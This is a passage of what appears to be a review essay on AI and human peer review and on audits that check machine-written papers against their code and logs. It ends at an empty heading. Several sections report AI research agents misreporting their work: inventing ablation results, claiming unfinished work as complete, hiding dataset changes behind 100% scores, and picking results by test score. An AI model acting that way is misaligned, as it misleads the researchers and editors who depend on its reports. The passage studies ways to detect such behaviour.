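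The mix of faults limits how much AI reviewers can gain from detecting contradictions better. In Chen and colleagues' audit of Agents4Science, 883 of the 1,027 fabricated claims were experiment fabrications, and AI reviewers had questioned about 10% of them. If a newer reviewer found 81% of the other 144 claims, which is GPT-5.5's best rate for planted errors, but still questioned only 10% of the experiment fabrications, the share of all fabricated claims caught would rise from 13.8% to about 20%. This estimate may be too low, because a stronger model might also notice more results that look implausible.

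Zubeldia and colleagues found that noticing one error in a paper didn't make a reviewer much more likely to notice another. If detections are independent, a reviewer that finds 40% of contradictions will find at least one of five about 92% of the time, so it should object to something in most carelessly fabricated papers. But reviewers also made several reasonable criticisms of each clean paper, so an objection alone wouldn't show that a paper was fabricated.

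## How AI reviewers compare with human referees

Human referees also miss most of the errors that experimenters plant in manuscripts. The best-known of these experiments took place at medical journals, long before language models could review papers.

### What human referees catch

In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when the authors' names are hidden or when they have to sign their reports, and neither made a significant difference. Some reviewers didn't know they were in a study and did about as well as the rest.

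Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, described a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The team randomly assigned the reviewers to one of two kinds of training or to a control group. As *Keep calm and carry on*, an article critical of peer review, recounts, the team planted nine major and five minor errors in three accepted papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average they found between 2.6 and about 3 of the nine major errors. (The 522 referees mentioned in the previous section were the largest of these groups.)

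According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organization that promotes open publishing in biology, both trained groups initially found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the benefit had disappeared six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, pooled trials with 616 reviewers and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports, although the results varied widely.

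Human referees do no better with naturally occurring faults than with planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomized trials.

These results are for single referees, and journals usually ask more than one. If three referees each had an independent 29% chance of noticing an error, at least one would notice it 64% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to notice.

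The trials also measured how many faults referees mention, which is weak evidence of how often they recognize invented data. Counting known frauds by who exposed them (a referee, a reader or a whistleblower) wouldn't give a detection rate either, because the count would leave out every fraud that nobody discovered. It would probably also leave out many that referees stopped, since journals don't usually announce that they have rejected a suspicious manuscript.

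At Agents4Science, human experts and organizers accepted at least 16 machine-written papers with fabricated claims. In the *MLR-Bench* study, which also used machine-written papers, human experts became suspicious of some implausible numbers. People can evidently catch some fabricated results from the text and miss others, but neither study reports how often they catch them.

### Forty-five scientists judge the reviews

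Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared AI reviews with the original referees' reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The journals had published the reports, and the papers' authors had posted their manuscripts online before review, so the AI reviewers could work from the version the referees saw. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each wrote up to five criticisms of every paper. They could open the supplementary files and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. For 74% of the papers, they could also read the submitted code.

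The team split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, and 45 scientists from the papers' subfields spent 469 hours judging them. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They rated the significance of the correct ones from 0 to 2, then decided whether those of at least marginal significance included enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst referee for each paper.

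| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance, if correct | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

A criticism met the combined standard if it was correct, earned the top rating for significance and gave enough evidence. GPT-5.2 did significantly better than the best referee on this standard, and the other two models were about level with that referee. But all three models made incorrect criticisms more often than the best referee did, at 14% to 18% compared with 8%.

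The best referees also did slightly better when the scientists judged whole reviews. GPT-5.2's review matched or exceeded the best referee's in 48.6% of these judgments, which is still a strong result because it was being compared with the best of up to three experts.

The two results can differ because the AI reviews were shorter, averaging 4.2 criticisms compared with 8.8 for the referees. A reviewer that lists only its strongest points will have a higher share of good ones. In total, the best referees received 544 ratings that met all three standards, and GPT-5.2 received 259.

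The models also did worse because they were limited to five criticisms. Kim and colleagues later built an automated version of the test, in which another model judges the criticisms. When they let GPT-5.4 make up to 15 criticisms instead of five, it raised 42% of the referees' best points instead of 27%, and the share of its criticisms that met all three standards didn't fall.

The models' lead depends mostly on their ratings for significance, and two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. The models also had to support each point with quotations, which probably raised their ratings for evidence. Because the papers appeared between 2020 and 2025, the models may have seen some of the published versions or the referees' reports during training.

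### What the models added and how much they repeated one another

Twenty-six percent of the AI criticisms matched nothing in the referees' reports. The scientists judged 82% of these new criticisms correct, and 48% met all three standards. The new criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant than those the referees had also made.

A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of a human referee's criticisms, almost the same share as another human referee did (26%). Three AI reviewers together raised 46%. If each had an independent 27% chance of raising a given criticism, the three together would have raised about 61%. They fell short partly because they kept raising the same issues, and partly because some points were hard for all of them.

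The team measured repetition directly by pairing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two human referees. This sixfold difference is partly due to length, because one shared point is one of 16 pairs when each review has four criticisms, but one of 81 when each has nine. Based on average lengths, two AI reviews of about four criticisms each would still have nearly four matching pairs, while two human reviews, which were twice as long, would have between two and three.

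Editors who replace all their referees with AI reviewers would get less variety than they might expect from the number of reviews. Replacing one referee would reduce variety much less, since an AI reviewer and a referee made the same point in only 5.1% of pairs. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement referees rather than replace them.

### Errors in the AI reviews

The scientists' comments covered 16 kinds of weakness in the AI reviews. The most common was ignorance of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2's review faulted a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to repeat it. The expert replied that the information stays inside CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that nobody expects the authors to publish it.

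In another common error, the reviewer said something was missing when the paper contained it. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a study of air pollution in China for failing to correct a known bias in climate models, but the paper described the correction in eight lines of text and an equation. Kim and colleagues attribute such errors to the amount of material the models handle. When a model's context window fills up, the model summarizes what it has read and can lose details.

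An AI reviewer that doesn't know a field's customs may treat private data as a sign that the data don't exist. One that overlooks a supplementary table may report that a claim has no experiment behind it. Both mistakes would cause false alarms in a search for fabricated results. A knowledgeable referee is less likely to make the first mistake, though a hurried one could easily make the second.

The scientists also praised the AI reviewers for checking statistics, reading code and comparing sections of a paper. One expert admitted to not reading code regularly because it takes too long. But all 82 papers had been good enough to publish, and the study didn't establish whether any contained fabricated results, so it can't show whether the models or the referees would have noticed fabrication.

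### The Harvard comparison

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares a newer model's reviews with unusually good human ones. It uses 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on papers before their authors submit them to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026, and 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review high or very high.

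Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed the same manuscripts, either with the experts' instructions and no tools or with a specially written prompt and web search. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, chosen because it came from a different company. It saw each pair of reviews in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's overall preference | AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, with no consistent choice in the other two |
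| GPT-5.5's preference in each of seven areas | AI review in at least 87% of pairs in every area |
| GPT-5.5's scores from 0 to 10 | AI reviews higher overall and in every area |
| Blind choices by three former journal editors | AI review in 26 of 30 judgments |
| Claims about the manuscript that its text contradicts | 5.5% for AI reviews, 15.9% for human reviews |
| Invented sources in the AI reviews | None |

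The figures for individual areas come from King and Worthington's summary of the paper. Those for contradicted claims come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). EconoTimes also noticed that a chart in the paper appears to show 134 wins instead of 132, but the difference is too small to matter.

Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, lists the seven areas: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. None is specifically about unsupported results. A reviewer who suspected invented data could say so under methods or weaknesses, but the scores wouldn't show it separately. The check for invented sources covers references in the reviews, and the check for contradicted claims covers reviewers' statements about the manuscripts. Neither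 tests whether the manuscripts' results are real.

Under this design, the judge also had little chance to penalize a reviewer for missing a fabricated result. GPT-5.5 based its overall choice on the two reviews alone, and the editors hadn't read the manuscripts either. If both reviews accepted an invented table, neither would be penalized. In a later check, GPT-5.5 also received the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs. But it could penalize a reviewer for missing a fabrication only if it detected the fabrication itself.

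The AI reviews' low error rate seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that the best referees were correct more often than the models. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than those models, which may explain some of the difference. The studies also judged errors differently. King and Worthington counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so a demand that ignores a field's customs would usually not count as an error. In Kim and colleagues' study, experts from the subfield could mark such a demand wrong.

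*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects several other objections from critics: almost all the papers were quantitative, a language model produced the areas of comparison, and the editors may not have known the papers' fields well enough to judge the reviews. King and Worthington say the collection includes purely qualitative and mathematical work, though we can't tell from this how much. The objection about the editors' knowledge is the most serious, because a confident and detailed review can impress an editor who can't tell whether its criticisms are right.

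The result doesn't seem to come just from a preference for AI prose. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage over human reviews of similar length and over human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. Erz also accepts that language models are excellent at reviewing papers and uses them before sending drafts to colleagues. King and Worthington's study is good evidence that a strong model can give authors useful comments on a draft, but they didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved their papers or whether the reviews would help an editor decide what to publish.

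### Two journals and a conference

King and Worthington cite two smaller comparisons from 2026 with opposite results. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles in *BMJ Open* and found that human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors at a cardiology journal rate reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which reviews an AI had written. The editors rated reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

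These results don't necessarily contradict each other. Rajakumar and colleagues looked at the points the reviewers raised, while Zancanaro and colleagues asked for ratings of quality. A clear, well-organized review can score highly even if it covers fewer problems.

The AAAI conference used AI reviews on a much larger scale. Verma reports that its system, built on GPT-5, reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than 24 hours, and that every paper also had at least two human reviews. In a survey, authors and committee members found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to the human ones for technical accuracy and suggested improvements. About half of the committee members and chairs who responded agreed that the AI had found problems that human reviewers would have missed. Respondents also thought it overemphasized minor issues, a complaint the 45 scientists shared.

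About one in seven of the committee members and chairs said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, while more than half said none had. These figures measure the reviews' influence, not their accuracy. An AI review could change someone's evaluation for a bad reason, and someone who ignored a correct warning would report no change. The survey also can't count fabricated results that everyone missed, because the respondents wouldn't know about them.

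A reviewer's comments can be useful even when its scores are not. In Verma's study, six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four of them accepted nearly every paper, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. Verma contrasts these rates with the conference's overall acceptance rate of less than 25%. That comparison is fair only if the 137 papers were typical of all submissions, because a higher rate would be reasonable if the sample had a larger share of accepted papers.

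*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) compared 12 models with human referees on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, and found that leniency varies greatly between models. On the ICLR 2025 papers, Llama-3.3-70B's scores averaged 1.8 points higher than the referees' on a ten-point scale, while GPT-5.4's averaged half a point lower. Overall, the models gave weak papers higher scores than the referees had. Some of that gap is due to chance, because papers with low human scores include some whose referees were unusually harsh, and almost any other reviewer would score those papers higher.

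Human referees complained more about unclear writing, while several models more often flagged missing details needed to repeat the work. Flagging these gaps could help expose a paper with no real experiment behind it, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether the models did this more often for papers with unreliable results.

### Usefulness, errors and fabrication

The question of whether AI reviewers are better than human referees could refer to any of three comparisons, and the evidence for each is very different.

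| Comparison | Evidence in favor of AI reviewers | Evidence in favor of human referees |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of comments | The Harvard study, the cardiology journal and the AAAI survey | *BMJ Open*, and the scientists' slight preference for the best referee's whole review |
| Errors and other faults found | Mostly correct criticisms that no referee had made, and high detection rates in some planted-error tests | Many of the referees' best criticisms that no AI reviewer had made |
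| Fabricated results caught | No comparison on equal terms | No comparison on equal terms |

The evidence now suggests that the strongest models write more useful reviews than an ordinary referee. Even the models in Kim and colleagues' study did better than the worst referee, and authors often get a referee like that. Whether AI reviews are better than the best human ones depends on whether one values the quality of each comment or the coverage of the whole review.

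GPT-5.5's best rate for planted errors, 81%, is not directly comparable with the 25% to 33% that referees reported in the medical trials. The papers and errors were different, and the best prompt told GPT-5.5 what to look for. The referees were reviewing a paper in the ordinary way and may have noticed some errors without mentioning them. A fair test would give both the same altered papers and instructions.

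Kim and colleagues compared AI reviewers and human referees on the same papers, although nobody knew how many faults those papers contained. Three AI reviewers together missed about 41% of the referees' best criticisms. The AI reviewers also found real problems that the referees had missed, so a journal that uses both should catch more than it would with either alone.

Newer models haven't clearly closed the gap with human referees. In the automated version of the test, Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39.0% of the referees' best criticisms, compared with 38.4% for Opus 4.5. But no reviewer should be expected to score close to 100%, because two good referees often disagree about what matters in a paper.

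None of these comparisons had AI reviewers and human referees assess the same set of papers with known fabricated results. *MLR-Bench* comes closest, but its AI judges had the code and logs, while the human experts mostly relied on the text.

Success on the first two comparisons doesn't show whether a reviewer would catch fabricated results. A review can improve an author's argument, correct three equations and recommend a clearer chart without questioning an invented table. The best referee in Kim and colleagues' study could miss the same fabrications as the best model, because people who review only the paper face the same limit.

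Comparing human referees with AI reviewers would be fairly easy. Researchers could take machine-written papers that someone had already audited against their code, and include some whose results were all supported to measure false alarms. They could then give the manuscripts to both groups under the same conditions and ask them to identify the doubtful results.

### The case for each kind of reviewer

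Supporters of AI review argue that it should be compared with the reviewer an editor would otherwise get. Turner cites the journal editor Paul Bloom, who compares AI with the typical tired, overworked and unpaid referee. A model can check every percentage in a long paper, read the supplementary files and do the same for a thousand more submissions. Referees could do much of this too, but the medical trials suggest that they usually don't, and training them has had little lasting effect.

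This argument is strong for faults visible in the paper. It also applies to careless fabrications that leave contradictions in the text. If a machine-written paper contains many numbers, patience may matter more than expertise, and a model is more likely than a human referee to check them all.

One argument for human referees is their field knowledge. An experienced physicist may know that a detector can't reach the precision a paper reports, even if nothing in the paper says so. The AI reviewers' mistakes about normal practice suggest that they are weaker here. But they have some of this knowledge, since the 45 scientists also praised them for technical depth in particular fields. A referee from outside the paper's specialty may know less than an AI reviewer.

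Referees can also question the authors, which matters more for fabrication than for most other faults because the answer can contain evidence that wasn't in the manuscript. A referee who finds five accuracies suspiciously regular can ask for the training logs, and the replies might be very different even for two papers with identical text. Most studies of AI reviewers, including those at AAAI and Agents4Science, tested a single review with no reply from the authors.

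But that advantage depends on what human referees ask for. A request to "clarify the experimental setup" may get only a better-written paragraph, which an AI-scientist system could supply without running anything. An AI reviewer could also ask for logs, if the journal passes on the request and insists on an answer. The benefit comes from the journal's power to demand evidence, whichever kind of reviewer suggests doing so.

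The last argument is about accountability. An editor can ask a referee to defend a judgment or stop inviting a careless one, and a referee who wrongly accuses someone of inventing data may have to answer for it. Turner accepts that AI can do much of the work of improving papers but argues that an accountable person must decide what to publish. That seems right for accusations of fabrication, given how often AI reviewers have flagged genuine papers. But accountability doesn't make people better at noticing fabrication, and an editor who signs off on an AI review without checking it adds little protection.

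One of King and Worthington's proposals would combine AI and human reviewers. As Turner describes it, a journal would publish an official review prompt. Authors would use it to revise their papers, then submit the final AI review with a letter explaining any remaining disagreements. The editor would read these alongside a second AI review, produced with a private prompt, and use human referees for hard cases.

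Access to the journal's AI reviewer could save months for people improving an honest draft. An AI-scientist system would use the reviewer's feedback to revise its papers, and in that arrangement a writing agent has answered criticism by inventing ablation studies. The private prompt might catch a paper tailored too closely to the public prompt. But if both reviews use only the manuscript, a consistent set of invented results could pass both, and the editor would have no reason to treat the paper as a hard case.

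## Reviewers that read the code and the logs

Invented results that are consistent with each other can pass every review that uses only the manuscript. One remedy is to give the reviewer the code, data and logs too. The AI judges in *MLR-Bench* had these files and scored papers more harshly than the human experts did, but the reviewer and the evidence both differed, so the harsher scores can't be attributed to the files alone. Luo and colleagues kept the reviewer the same and changed only what it could read.

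### Four faults, with and without the files

Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 an artificial task that can't have appeared in any model's training data. The systems had to learn a hidden rule that accepts some strings of coloured shapes and rejects others. Because the team controlled the data, it could design a separate test for each of four faults.

The first fault was choosing easy benchmarks. Each system picked from a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty. When the list included the best earlier score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist-v2's choices came from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when the scores were left out. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty.

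To test for leaked data, the team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a method that hadn't trained on the test set could hardly score above 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test set. But The AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 100% in three of 20 runs, after cutting down the supplied dataset or generating its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

The test for misused metrics gave the two systems a choice of equally valid measures, one of which made the results look better. The team found no sign that either system deliberately chose that one, although Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the instructions mentioned first.

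The last fault was selecting results after seeing them. The team gave each system five finished experiments, then swapped their test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist-v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterwards. Choosing experiments by their test scores makes the reported scores too high, even when every number is genuine.

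For the detection test, the team assembled 200 projects for each fault, half of them faulty. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's lighter models from 2025, judged the projects first from the paper alone and then with the logs and code added.

| Fault | Detection rate, paper only | False-alarm rate, paper only | Detection rate, with files | False-alarm rate, with files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Badly chosen benchmark | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
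| Leaked data | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metric | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selected results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model was close to guessing when it had only the paper, with 51.4% of its answers correct, but it got 74.0% correct when it also had the files. Its detection rate rose while its false-alarm rate fell, so the files did more than make it more willing to object. Its *d′*, which measures how well it separated faulty projects from sound ones, rose from 0.07 to 1.31. For comparison, o3 scored about 1 on the same scale for telling invented papers from genuine ones.

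A false-alarm rate of 30% is still high. If 100 of 1,000 papers had one of these faults, the model would flag about 78 of them along with 270 sound papers.

The test probably overstates somewhat how much the code and logs help reviewers. Leaked data and misused metrics were rare in the systems' own work, so the team planted them. In the leakage cases, it edited the code and then altered the logs to match. If the manuscript stayed the same, a reviewer that read only the paper had no evidence of the leak. The prompts also described each fault in detail. But a 2026 model would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The faults were mostly in work that was actually done, so the test doesn't measure how much the files help reviewers catch invented results.

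### Access to the files is not enough

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. An AI reviewer that saw only the papers scored each one from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with read-only access to the project files. Two members of the team also checked each paper against its files by hand.

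| Agent that wrote the papers | Score, paper only | Score, with files | Papers that did not match their files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Kimi Code with K2.5 | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

The paper-only reviewer scored Claude Code's papers half a point higher than Codex's. With the files, the scores were almost equal, which seems fairer given how many more of Claude Code's papers had mismatches. But Kimi Code's scores fell no more than Claude Code's, although more than twice as many of its papers had mismatches. Scores also reflect novelty, clarity and other qualities, so they are an imprecise measure of fabrication. The two sets of reviews came from different reviewers with different instructions, so access to the files may not explain the whole drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of AI review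 were still too generous compared with human judgment.

A sharper test used a yes-or-no verdict for each project. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, worked with projects from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve on published AI models and writes a report on each attempt. They checked 96 projects by hand, with Claude Code suggesting possible problems, and found that 28 had at least one mismatch between the report and the code. Then they tried three ways of auditing the same projects, all using GPT-5.4. The published percentages imply these counts:

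| Audit procedure | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code-reading audit adapted from Luo and colleagues | 28 of 28 | 66 of 68 |
| Codex, a general coding agent | 19 of 28 | 47 of 68 |
| ReAgent, the team's own system | 23 of 28 | 16 of 68 |

Codex had access to the complete project and could run it, but it flagged 68% of the faulty projects and 69% of the sound ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. The adapted audit flagged nearly every project. Luo and colleagues designed the original audit to find different faults, so the adapted version's poor result is weak evidence about how well the original finds those faults.

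ReAgent did much better with the same underlying model. It first records the dataset, settings, measure and reported value for each claim, then looks for the code that should have produced that value. It then runs the relevant experiment and compares the output. FABSCORE, the tool that audited the Agents4Science papers, also works claim by claim. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit with four checks, including one in which a language model reads the methods section and the code side by side. Asking a reviewer in general terms to find problems in a folder of files seems to produce the same vague suspicion as asking it to find problems in a manuscript.

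### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

The largest test of this kind on recent models is *Into the Unknown*, from October 2026. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The topics include quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science, and all the work can be done on a computer.

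Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems. They received the original paper, its code and data, and a written specification that included the integrity rules. They had no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the program restarted it up to five times and had it check whether the work was complete. So the agents can't have failed because they didn't know the rules or ran out of time.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission by reading its paper, code and logs and answering about 18 integrity questions written for that problem. It did this four times per submission, and a submission passed a question only if it passed in at least three of the four readings. A submission that failed any question failed overall.

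| Model behind the agent | Submissions that passed every question | Submissions that passed at least 90% | Average share of questions passed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 59.5% |
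| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 54.4% |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, 114 of the 135 submissions failed, and 104 would still fail if the pass mark were lowered to 90%. The weaker agents broke about a third or more of the rules each time. Models differ enormously, and GPT-6 Astra's record suggests that the problem is shrinking among the most advanced models.

*Into the Unknown* sorts the failures into overlapping categories. In 90 submissions the paper and the code didn't match, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the paper falsely claimed that some work was complete. Far fewer submissions used held-out test data during development (23) or misreported a baseline (15). Only two presented typed-in results as computed ones.

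### How far to trust the judge

In one of its two tests of the judging procedure, *Into the Unknown* had scientists read three anonymous machine-written papers that followed up the scientists' own work and write down their criticisms. It then checked whether the judge's answers included each criticism. The lists of questions the judge answered covered all 41 comments on whether a paper had met its goal, and the judge agreed with every one. They covered 94% of the 133 comments on major weaknesses, and the judge agreed with 83% of those. For comments on quality and impact, the figures were 75% and 64%.

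The agreement on the science is good, but the comparison hardly tests the integrity verdicts, because the scientists weren't asked whether the experiments had been run as described.

The second test measured consistency by having each judge grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of them. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for only 69.2%, although it was more consistent on individual integrity questions (92.7% to 87.6%). This is possible because one changed answer can reverse a verdict, while a submission that already fails several questions will fail regardless. Combining four readings reduces the effect of random errors but doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' second judge was also more lenient than the first.

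### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed all 540 of the benchmark's judgments to see which questions the submissions had failed. Submissions failed questions about whether the code matched the paper 52% of the time, questions about tracing numbers 38% of the time, and questions about typed-in results only 1% of the time. In a typical failure, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320.

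The team then checked 256 individual numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 came from the result that the paper described. Another 47 appeared in the agent's files only as something else, such as the standard deviation of a different experiment, and six did not appear at all. The files therefore contained 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers (89%). The team had deliberately oversampled some kinds of number, and correcting for that lowers the share to 81%.

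This figure may overstate misattribution, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When the team changed the last digits of reported numbers, 88% of the resulting false values still matched an entry. An invented number would usually match something too, and the annotators would then probably have labelled it as misattributed. In one paper, the value given for a quantum circuit's overhead, 1.57, appeared in the files as the number of seconds a step had taken, which looks more like coincidence than misattribution. Most of the team's other published examples involve closely related results, so coincidence can't explain them all, but more than one in five unsupported numbers could be inventions.

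The simplest automatic check, searching the files for each reported value, is unreliable because the files contain so many numbers. It accepted all 158 traceable numbers but also 50 of the 53 untraceable ones.

### Matching the context and testing with decoys

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also asks whether a matching number describes the right thing. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

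1. It extracts numbers from the paper, along with the words around them. For a number in a table, these are the row label, column header and caption.
2. It collects every number in the agent's result files and logs, with the labels attached to each. It ignores the code and the paper's own text, since a number written there isn't evidence that an experiment produced it.
3. For each number in the paper, it finds the entries that round to the same value and scores how well their labels match the paper's wording.
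4. It repeats the scoring with up to ten decoys, which are false values close to the real one.
5. It certifies the number if the best score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high.

If *C* is the set of meaningful words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words attached to an entry in the files, the score is

*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / √(|*C* ∪ *E*| × |*C*|).

The numerator counts the shared words. The denominator lowers the score of entries with long, generic labels, because those labels share a word with almost any sentence.

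One paper stated that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. The files had an entry labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487, which scored 0.38 as a match. The decoys ran from 0.8739 to 0.8759, and none scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper gave 0.1000 as the result for one of its models. The best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker withheld certification. A simple search would have accepted the number because it appeared 24 times in the files. Human annotators reached the same conclusion as the checker about both numbers.

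Matching the context provides most of the protection against misattribution. The decoys protect against coincidental matches, reducing the share of known false values that the checker certifies from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The checker can still accept a false claim when most of the words match. Suppose the paper about the image classifier credits the baseline's 84.2% to the new method. The sentence contains the words "classifier", "mean", "test" and "accuracy", and the log entry has "baseline", "mean", "test" and "accuracy". They share three of five different words, so the score is 3/√(5 × 4), or 0.67, far above the threshold. The checker would certify the claim unless a decoy fit equally well.

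### The checker and a language model

The team also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the annotators' guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries for each number. The model could not open other files.

| Method | Traceable numbers accepted | Untraceable numbers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Searching for the value | 158 of 158 | 50 of 53 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 19 of 53 |
| Checker with context and decoys | 78 of 158 | 7 of 53 |

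Claude recognized nearly all the genuine numbers but accepted more than a third of the untraceable ones. All 19 of its mistakes were misattributions; a plausible entry with the right value seems to have been enough for it to accept a number. The checker made fewer such mistakes but failed to certify half the genuine numbers.

The checker and the language model work better together. Among the labelled numbers that the team hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using a language model to sort the rest for human review.

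Across 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% in the other seven agents'. This supports the benchmark's results, because GPT-6 Astra had judged its own papers, while the checker uses no language model and so can't favour its own work. But the checker processed only four of GPT-6 Astra's papers, and they had fewer chances to get a number wrong because they contained about 28 eligible numbers each, compared with 147 for the average submission.

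### Missing files and long experiments

An audit can't begin without a project's files. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 92 of their 188 projects, 79 of them because a dataset or trained model was unavailable. In *Into the Unknown*, 128 of the 135 submissions had inadequate files or records, even though the specification had listed what to supply.

A file can also be present but unusable. One AutoSOTA report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but Shen and colleagues' system could reproduce only 30.66. The system couldn't run the whole experiment because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. It recorded the result as blocked rather than as a mismatch.

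Not counting missing files against a paper is fair for one project, but as a general policy it makes leaving files out the safer choice for an author with something to hide. A conference that always penalizes missing files will punish honest authors whose data are private or too large to share.

Size and running time also limit these reviewers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker only reads files, but it ran out of time on 15 submissions, and storage limits ruled out another 16. Repeating an experiment takes far longer, and an auditing agent may take shortcuts, as a writing agent does. In one of Shen and colleagues' cases, Codex replaced an evaluation with a simpler one to save computing time and wrongly concluded that it couldn't verify the result. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got exactly the reported figure, 99.42.

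### Judges that check only a few numbers

A judge with access to every file may still look at very little of what the files contain. In *Into the Unknown*, an average of 2.4 integrity questions per submission were about tracing numbers, while a typical paper contained well over 100 numbers.

Claude Opus 5.5's papers failed only 14% of the judge's questions about tracing numbers, not much worse than GPT-5.6 Sol's 8%. But the checker certified only 14% of their numbers, about the same share as for agents that had failed every integrity check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the headline results were correct but many of the less important ones could not be traced. They read 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand and found that some were genuine but appeared in sentences with many other numbers, while others were not in any file because the agent had calculated them while writing.

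Checking a few headline numbers is sensible when time is limited and the only aim is to decide whether the main conclusion holds, but it's a poor way to find an invented ablation study, because ablation results are rarely among those numbers.

### Logs that match an invented result

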